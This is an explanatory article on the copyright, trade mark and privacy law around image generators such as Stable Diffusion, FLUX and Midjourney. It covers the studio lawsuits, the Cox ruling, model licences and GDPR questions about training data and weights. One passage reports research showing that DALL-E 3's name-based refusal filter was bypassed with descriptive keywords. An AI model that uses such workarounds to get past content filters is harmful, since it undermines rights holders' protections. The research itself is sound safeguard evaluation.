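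An output can infringe the copyright in a character without matching any single picture of that character. In DC Comics v. Towle, a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright protects "sufficiently distinctive" elements within a work, such as comic-book characters. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, 2025) gives the example of a generated picture of a character dancing, which would infringe even if the training set showed that character only standing.

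A model can learn a character from thousands of different pictures, much as it learns what a bicycle looks like. Deduplication doesn't remove most of those pictures because they aren't near-duplicates. A search of the training pictures for one that the output copies could also find no match.

Copyright doesn't protect an artist's style alone. An illustrator who combines watercolour with thin ink outlines can't stop others from doing the same. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new federal right in style. But a picture in someone's style may also copy a particular drawing. In 1987 a New York court held that the poster for *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed a magazine cover by Saul Steinberg, because it shared details of the buildings and lettering as well as the general look. Artists who object only to imitation of their style need other arguments, such as a claim that the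 training was unlawful.

Logos and watermarks fall mainly under trade mark law, which protects the signs customers use to identify a supplier. The owner has to show that the defendant used the sign in business and, in most cases, that people could be confused about who supplied the product.

### How often models draw protected characters

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which researchers prompted image models for 50 characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each was recognisable. In the main tests, on an open model called Playground v2.5, about 60% of the characters appeared when the prompt named them, and about 48% when it described them in 60 words without the name. The keywords "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario.

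Keywords worked best when they often appeared with the character's name in LAION captions. With 20 of these keywords, Playground drew more characters than with the 60-word descriptions. This fits how such models learn. If most training pictures captioned with "videogame" and "plumber" show Mario, the average velocity for those words will lead towards Mario. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman but drew both from keywords, so users can easily get around a filter that checks only for names, even by accident.

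Sarna and colleagues, who work for the insurer Munich Re, used the same 50 characters to test Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt, and had people judge the pictures. In prompts that named the character, adding an instruction to make it an original creation, "legally distinct from copyrighted material", cut the share of pictures judged infringing by 85% on Stable Diffusion 2 but by only 8% on Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers think larger models may memorise more. Stable Diffusion 3 also has a stronger text encoder, so the name may have kept more of its influence in a long prompt.

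Replacing the character's name with keywords as well, and using guidance to steer away from that character, gave much better results. Together, these measures cut infringement by 98% compared with the plain prompt, though Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt still drew some protected characters.

The rates that Jin and colleagues measured for FLUX.1 [schnell] depended heavily on which AI model judged the pictures, and automatic detection can produce many false alarms. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) reports that one detector found 90% of the Spider-Man pictures, but only 40% of its flags were correct.

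The broadest recent test comes from Sony AI, whose parent company owns many film and game characters. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (March 2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 models on 201 characters, celebrities and logos. They used nine prompts for each subject, three with the name and six with only a description, or 1,809 in total. An AI judge then checked every picture for recognisable content.

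All 11 models available only as services refused some prompts, though at very different rates. FLUX.1 [dev], one of three open models the team ran on its own machines, refused none. Every model readily produced recognisable protected content. The models refused prompts for logos least often, and logos appeared most often in the outputs. Hoag and colleagues warn that their prompts may have triggered more refusals than ordinary ones would, since even the prompts that named a character included details such as its franchise. They also point out that recognising a character isn't the legal test for infringement.

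### Getty's watermarks

Getty won a small part of its UK case against Stability AI in November 2025, when the High Court found that some Stable Diffusion outputs infringed Getty's trade marks by reproducing the ISTOCK watermark or, in version 2.1, the GETTY IMAGES watermark. The court rejected Getty's claim that the outputs had harmed the marks' reputation, and made no finding on passing off, a related claim about misleading customers.

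Mrs Justice Joanna Smith called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). She couldn't determine that the infringements were widespread or continued after the version 2 models, and saw no basis for additional damages. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Stable Diffusion 3 infringes anyone's trade marks, and has no bearing on FLUX's outputs.

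Stability AI blamed the person typing the prompt and accused Getty of "wilful contrivance" in producing its examples. By Getty's account, which Tobitt quotes, the court held the model's provider responsible because the provider controls the training pictures. That reasoning makes sense for watermarks, because someone who asks for a news photograph doesn't normally want another company's name across it, and the name appears only because it was in the training pictures. The argument is weaker when a user deliberately asks for a logo. Copyright also has its own rules about who made a copy.

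### The studios' suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles on June 11, 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes the case as the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) compares Midjourney's service to "a virtual vending machine", because a subscriber who types a short request for Darth Vader or the Minions in a particular setting gets a high-quality picture of them.

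The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement, meaning the company itself copies and distributes their characters. They also claim secondary infringement, which makes a company liable for what its users do. Midjourney already blocks some violent and nude pictures, so the studios argue that it could also reject prompts for their characters and screen its outputs. Midjourney's main defence is that its use of the studios' works is fair use.

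Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September 2025, and the court combined the two cases that November. The judge told the parties to try private mediation by August 19, 2026, as Graphic Policy's *Court Suggests Disney v. Midjourney Go to Mediation* (2025) reports. The case was still active on September 29, 2026, when a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out. The studios can then search the training files directly.

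Midjourney will probably argue that its subscribers make the pictures. US courts generally hold a party directly liable for infringement only if it caused the copying. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that cable customers who pressed "record" made the copies, even though the cable company's computers stored them. But those customers chose a specific programme to copy, while someone who types "videogame, plumber" doesn't describe Mario's appearance. Midjourney selected the training pictures and runs the model, so it contributes much more to that output than the cable company did to a recording.

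In a related case, a judge in the same court refused in May 2026 to dismiss the studios' suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video and image generator Hailuo AI. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that sample outputs made it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The studios had also alleged that the outputs contained costumes and background details that the prompts didn't mention. The judge has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

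### What the Supreme Court changed

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a company liable for its users' copyright infringement. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after being told they were downloading pirated music. The Court overturned the verdict. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that knowing about infringement is no longer enough for contributory liability. The company must have encouraged the infringement or provided a service "tailored to that infringement".

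The decision relies on two older cases. In 1984 the Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, because people could use them for many lawful purposes, such as recording a programme to watch later. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster had promoted its software for copying music and films. An image model that can draw almost anything looks more like the video recorder, unless its maker advertises it for drawing protected characters.

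The ruling has already affected AI cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks them, reports that a New York judge refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory claims against Microsoft. In July, Midjourney asked for judgment on the studios' contributory claim, arguing that the studios hadn't alleged affirmative encouragement. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) summarises the motion. The judge had not ruled by mid-October, and no later decision appears to be public.

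The Cox decision may not protect the makers of image models. It doesn't cover direct infringement, which includes the copying done for training. The case also concerned a company that carried files its customers had found elsewhere, whereas an image model produces the picture.

Encouraging infringement also remains unlawful. The secondary claim against MiniMax survived because the company had allegedly advertised Hailuo with the studios' characters, and Disney and Universal make a similar allegation against Midjourney. A specific feature can also support a claim. A contributory claim against NVIDIA survived because its toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

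Copyright owners can also claim vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios say Midjourney's motion ignores this theory. Midjourney can block prompts, but it's less clear that it profits directly from infringement. An appeals court cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Midjourney also sells subscriptions, so the studios may need to show that people subscribe partly to get pictures of protected characters.

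Trade mark owners may find it easier to hold an intermediary liable. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* notes that US trade mark law has an older and potentially broader rule for intermediaries, under which a company can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing.

### When anyone can download the model

If someone downloads FLUX.2 [dev], asks for Darth Vader and sells the result as a poster, the seller is the obvious defendant. US statutory damages can reach $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A user who uploads a photograph to FLUX.1 Kontext and publishes a lightly edited version is in a similar position, because the user supplied the protected work. The model's maker bears more responsibility when a harmless phrase produces a character or a shop photograph, because the protected details then come from the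 weights.

A company that runs a public model on its own servers is in much the same position as Midjourney. It generates the picture, may charge for it, and can filter prompts and outputs. It can argue that it didn't choose the training pictures, which would help if a court followed the reasoning that Getty describes, but it would still be distributing the output. If a court decided that the model's weights contained a protected picture, a website that only hosts the weights for download might avoid damages under US law by removing the file when the copyright owner complained.

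Cox probably helps developers who publish their model weights more than it helps Midjourney. A general image model has many lawful uses, and its developer can't see or block what users generate once they have downloaded it, which makes vicarious liability hard to prove. In August 2024, Judge Orrick allowed the artists suing Stability AI to claim that it had induced infringement through Stable Diffusion. He ruled before Cox, and the artists may now need clearer evidence that the company encouraged infringement. But if the weights themselves contain a copy of a work, publishing them could infringe directly, and Cox would be no defence.

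European courts may divide responsibility differently. In the case over song lyrics, the Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs because simple prompts had produced the lyrics. That reasoning would apply most easily to FLUX models that Black Forest Labs runs as a service. In the UK, a company also infringes if it authorises someone else's copying. But in 1988 the House of Lords held that Amstrad had not authorised illegal copying by selling tape recorders that could duplicate cassettes, because buyers decided what to copy. The makers of downloadable models could make the same argument, at least about users who ask for a character by name.

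### What the licences require

The makers' licences set rules for anyone who downloads the models. Black Forest Labs releases FLUX.2 [dev] and the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] under a non-commercial licence, and the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence.

| Model | Commercial use of the model | Use of outputs | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Free below $1 million in annual revenue | User owns them as far as the law allows | Not required, but infringing uses are banned |
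| FLUX.1 [dev] | Needs a separate licence | Commercial use allowed, except to train a competing model | Filter or review for unlawful or infringing content |
| FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein] 9B | Needs a separate licence | Commercial use allowed, except to train a competing model | Filter or review for unlawful or infringing content |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Allowed | No special limits | Not required |

Black Forest Labs added the filter requirement for FLUX.1 [dev] in 2025, after many people had downloaded the model. The requirement could help the company show that it doesn't encourage infringement. It also gives the company grounds to act against a business that runs the model without checks.

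None of these licences limits the rights of photographers or film studios, who never agreed to them. Stability AI tells users that they own their outputs, but it can only give up its own claim to the pictures, not Disney's. A business that generates an image of Darth Vader with the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] may comply fully with Apache 2.0 and still infringe Disney's copyright.

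## What rights do people shown in the training pictures have?

In the EU and the UK, people can ask a developer what data it holds about them, object to its use in training and demand its deletion, regardless of who owns the photograph's copyright. These rights work fairly well for published pictures, less well for training sets, and hardly at all for model weights that others have already downloaded. US law protects people mainly against face scans and commercial use of their likeness.

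A wedding photographer can license a picture to a developer but can't sign away the couple's rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the UK kept in similar form when it left. The EU's text and data mining exceptions don't remove those rights, because they are exceptions to copyright only. LAION could therefore win the final appeal in Kneschke's copyright case and still have legal obligations to the people in its pictures. The couple also keep their rights if someone posts the picture publicly, since the GDPR has no general exemption for public information.

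### What an audit of scraped pictures found

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion web addresses of pictures with their captions, released in 2023 for academic research. Its makers drew on Common Crawl, as LAION did, and say their collection overlaps substantially with LAION's. Nothing public shows that Stability AI or Black Forest Labs used CommonPool, so the audit is evidence of what large web collections contain, but only indirect evidence of what these two companies trained on.

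In April 2025, the team downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the whole. About a fifth of the pictures no longer loaded. Software read any text in the rest and flagged possible personal details, such as names and card numbers. The team then checked flagged pictures by hand, because many flags were wrong.

The researchers found passports, driving licences, US social security numbers, credit cards with their security codes, and birth certificates, some of them children's. They did not estimate how many of these documents the full collection holds, but they did estimate the number of CVs. A keyword search produced 3,634 pictures, of which 805 were legible CVs or cover letters of apparently real people. The team matched 168 of these to someone with a public presence online, usually through a LinkedIn profile that shared at least three details. Multiplying by a thousand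 to cover the full collection gives 168,000, with a sampling-error range of 136,000 to 200,000. The real number is probably higher, since the search used English keywords and the count left out people without a public profile.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by having the download program blur every face that a detector found. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 random pictures. It reported faces in 1,445 pictures where the first had found none. The researchers checked these and found that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. That is 0.85% of the sample, which suggests about 109 million such pictures in the full collection, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise. However, 52 of the 854 pictures came with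 a name, and 48 showed a child.

The widely quoted 100 million is therefore only the number of pictures with faces that the blurring missed. Amazon's detector found at least one face in about 19% of the sample, which would be roughly 2.4 billion pictures in the whole collection. Anyone who downloads CommonPool can switch the blurring off, and developers of image generators have a reason to, because a model trained on blurred faces would presumably draw blurred faces.

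### Is it lawful to train on pictures of people?

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis for collecting the couple's picture and another look at that basis for each later use. Nobody can get consent from millions of strangers, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of European data-protection authorities, applies the three-part test for this to AI models:

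1. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work just as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

Building an image generator should pass the first part. But the EDPB adds in a footnote that other laws, such as the EU copyright directive, can affect whether an interest is lawful. A developer that ignores photographers' opt-outs could therefore weaken its position on privacy as well.

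Necessity is harder to show. A model that draws people has to learn from pictures of people, but it doesn't need anybody's passport or CV. It could also learn from pictures of people who were paid and agreed to the training, so a developer would have to explain why there weren't enough of these pictures or why they wouldn't work as well.

The third part depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB tells regulators to consider who made the picture public, what kind of website it came from, whether the person has any relationship with the developer and whether they know the picture is online. The couple probably expected wedding guests and the photographer's future customers to see their picture. A developer can improve its case by skipping websites whose owners object to scraping, by waiting between collection and training to give people time to object, and by letting anyone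 opt out without giving a reason. Hong and colleagues doubt that a developer who scrapes indiscriminately would pass.

In the closest court ruling, from May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had by then improved its notices and made its objection forms easier to use. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, told Computer Weekly that if even Meta can rely on legitimate interests, many other companies probably can too. His conclusion seems too generous to companies that scrape the web. Meta could notify its users in the app before training, but a company that collects wedding pictures from other people's websites has no way to reach the couple. The ruling also came in urgent proceedings. The law professor Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme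 zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, calls it an extreme example of a court weighing interests on the basis of unproven assertions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. They would still have to pass the balancing test.

### Photographs, biometric data and other sensitive data

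A developer relying on legitimate interests also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, to use sensitive data. This includes data about health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone.

According to the GDPR's recitals, a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified. Clearview AI did this when it scraped photographs from social media to build a face-recognition database. Training an image generator normally doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't involve identifying the people in the pictures. Hong and colleagues treat face pictures as biometric data more or less by default, which goes further than the GDPR.

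But images can be sensitive for other reasons. One picture in the audit showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The GDPR's exception for public information covers only what people have manifestly made public about themselves. It doesn't apply when a newspaper or a relative posted the picture, though developers sometimes argue that such information was already public.

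The EU's Court of Justice made this problem worse for developers in 2023, in another case about Meta. It ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The ruling, read literally, would make almost any large scraped collection unlawful. The EDPB quotes it but leaves sensitive data out of its analysis, and the Cologne court did not stop Meta on this ground. The ruling's reach is probably the biggest open question about whether scraped image collections are legal under the GDPR.

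### Do the weights contain personal data?

If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR stops applying once training is over. The EDPB accepts a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone could extract their personal data from the weights or obtain it through prompts, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may ask for more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can reach. The developer has to document its tests, and passing them is evidence that the model resists the attacks it tried, but not others.

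Stable Diffusion 1.4 fails this test, because researchers recovered a named woman's portrait from it, and Yarkoni and colleagues got a clothing model's face from a T-shirt prompt. FLUX.1 [schnell] probably fails too, because it draws recognisable celebrities when a prompt names them, and celebrities also have data-protection rights. The likeness doesn't have to be exact, because the EDPB counts statistically inferred information as personal data even when it is inaccurate.

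Training on the wedding couple's picture doesn't necessarily put personal data about them in the weights. If the model kept nothing specific to the picture, the weights contain nothing about the couple to erase, though the couple keep their rights over the training set. They would struggle to find out whether the model kept anything, because membership tests hardly work on large models.

Add-ons that users train on one person's photographs, so that the model can draw that person on request, are a much clearer case of personal data. The EDPB similarly says that a model trained on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it cannot be anonymous.

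### Hamburg's opposite view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority, the HmbBfDI, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. It gave two main reasons. First, a language model cuts text into tokens, fragments such as "M", "ia" and "ller" that also occur in unrelated words, and learns only how likely they are to follow one another. None of these links refers to a particular Mia Müller. Second, extracting training text usually takes a targeted attack that requires skill, money and the original data for comparison, while EU law counts only ways of identifying people that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort.

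On this view, a company that merely stores a language model isn't processing personal data, and people have no right to have the model itself corrected or erased. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, the developer is responsible for that, and a business that uses the model isn't affected.

The argument about fragments is weak even for text, because a model can use the links between fragments to put a name and a fact back together. It is weaker still for pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 also divides its latents into tokens, but that doesn't matter if the model outputs a recognisable face. A detailed face also usually identifies one person, unlike a name such as Mia Müller, which many people may share.

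The argument about effort depends on the AI model. Typing a T-shirt prompt takes no special skill. Identifying the clothing model took research, but her friends would have recognized her at once. Hamburg's reasoning is strongest for the large majority of people, whose pictures have probably left nothing in the AI model that anyone could recover.

Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority expressly gave up its 2024 view at the Cologne hearing. In a press release from the same month, *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the authority warns that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. The German federal regulator, BfDI (2025), also says that models can reproduce personal information from their training data.

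### What unlawful training does to later use

Whether the weights are anonymous also decides how much trouble unlawful training causes later. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- **The developer uses a model that still contains personal data.** Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. It counts against the developer in the balancing test.
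- **Another company uses such a model.** That company must make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation.
- **The model is truly anonymous.** The GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the unlawful training has no effect on later use. Regulators can still punish the training.

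A business that downloads FLUX.2 [dev] can search for rulings against Black Forest Labs, but it can hardly check where the training pictures came from, because the company hasn't published a list of sources. The EDPB asks for a more thorough check where the risk to people is greater, so a studio making pictures of teapots could probably check less thoroughly than one making pictures of people.

Regulators can fine the developer, order it to delete some or all of the training data, or order it to delete the model. Any order has to be proportionate, and regulators can consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Deleting a large model would be hard to justify over a single wedding picture, but easier if most of the training data had been collected unlawfully.

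### A bride finds her own face

Suppose a shop uses the wedding picture as the sample photograph in its picture frames, and dozens of other shops repost it. Years later, a design studio in Lyon types "oak picture frame" into a downloaded FLUX model and puts the result in an advertisement, and the bride recognises herself in it.

Her strongest claim is against the studio. Because it chose to publish the picture, it has to tell her what it holds, consider her objection, and delete the picture unless it has an overriding reason to keep it. The studio might reply that the face is invented and resembles hers by chance. She could counter by showing that the prompt keeps producing the same face, whatever the starting noise. But winning would remove only this advertisement, and the next studio can generate her face again. If a hobbyist generates it at home and shows nobody, the GDPR doesn't apply,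 because it exempts purely personal activities.

Black Forest Labs is based in Germany, so the GDPR covers its training wherever its computers are. The bride can ask whether her picture was in the training data and, if so, where the company got it. The company normally has a month to answer. She is entitled to any available information about the source, so she could learn more than a photographer can from the FLUX 3 summary, which names no suppliers. Trade secrets can limit what the company has to tell her, but they don't justify withholding everything.

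The company can't act on her request if it can't find her in the collection. If she sent the wedding picture, a program like the one Stability AI used for deduplication could look for near-copies of it. Finding other pictures of her would require face recognition. The company would have to compute a face template for everyone in the collection, creating biometric data about billions of faces to answer one person's request. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to identify someone, so it could reasonably refuse.

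She can also object to the training for reasons related to her situation. The company then has to stop using her picture unless it can show compelling grounds, so it would probably leave the picture out of the next training run. The objection comes too late for a model that is already trained, as Hamburg's data protection authority told Meta's users.

The remaining right is erasure. Deleting a file from the training set is easy once the company has found it, although the next collection could pick up copies from other shops' websites. Removing her face from the weights is much harder. Pesch considers such removal laborious but usually possible for language models, contrary to what providers say. Pesch also cites research suggesting that removing one person's data can make other people's easier to extract, and thinks a filter may be enough in some cases. But a filter on a service such as FLUX.2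 [pro] would not affect the copy in Lyon.

The GDPR requires a company that erases data to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A website that requires a login to download a model might have a list of accounts, but its operator wouldn't know who had copied the file from someone else. A notice also can't force a downloader outside the EU to install a corrected version.

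The website that hosts the weights may be able to remove them, but the bride would first have to show that the file contains her personal data, and the host can reply that it doesn't know what the numbers mean. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held the operator of an online marketplace responsible for an advertisement that used a woman's photographs without her consent. A court might not extend that ruling to model hosts, because a person can't be seen in a weights file as the woman could be in the advertisement.

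Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A member of LAION referred the person to the website with the picture, saying the website was responsible because LAION hosted no pictures itself.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the bride's rights would depend on her state. California's privacy law lets residents ask larger businesses to disclose and delete their personal information. Since January 2025 it has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it, which is close to the EDPB's position. But the law excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public, or that appeared in widely distributed media. Hong and colleagues argue that a program collecting billions of pictures can't form a reasonable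 belief about any of them. No court appears to have tested that argument on an image generator.

Illinois has the strictest biometric law. A company must get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The law excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, though courts have held that a face scan made from a photograph can be one. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the scan must also be able to identify someone. An image generator's latents and weights don't obviously meet that condition. A developer takes a greater risk if it runs face recognition itself, as Black Forest Labs did when it tested whether FLUX.1 Kontext kept people recognisable after an edit.

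Location is another obstacle. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon over a face dataset that IBM had built from Flickr photographs. Both companies won in 2022 because they had handled the dataset mainly outside Illinois.

Many states also recognise a right of publicity, which stops others from using a person's name or likeness commercially without permission. If the studio were in California, the bride could sue it over the advertisement, but she would have to prove that it used her likeness knowingly. That could be difficult, because the studio had only asked for a picture frame. The developer would be harder to sue, since it used her picture to adjust weights and never showed her face to sell anything. Tennessee's 2024 law also covers tools whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness without permission. It could apply to an add-on trained to imitate one singer, but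 is unlikely to apply to FLUX.2, which can draw almost anything.

### Sexual and deceptive pictures

Removing a woman's photographs from the training set would do little to protect her from fake nude pictures, because an abuser can upload a photograph of her to an editing model. The model learns to draw naked bodies from its training pictures, so filtering out explicit ones, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 3, can make this abuse harder, at least until users train the downloaded weights further.

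Regulators' best-known recent actions on image generators concern fake sexual images of real people. In October 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates fake nudes from ordinary photographs, to stop processing Italian users' data. In February 2026 the British and Irish authorities opened investigations after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in pictures on X. Grok used FLUX.1 to generate pictures in 2024, but xAI replaced it with its own model by the end of that year. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.
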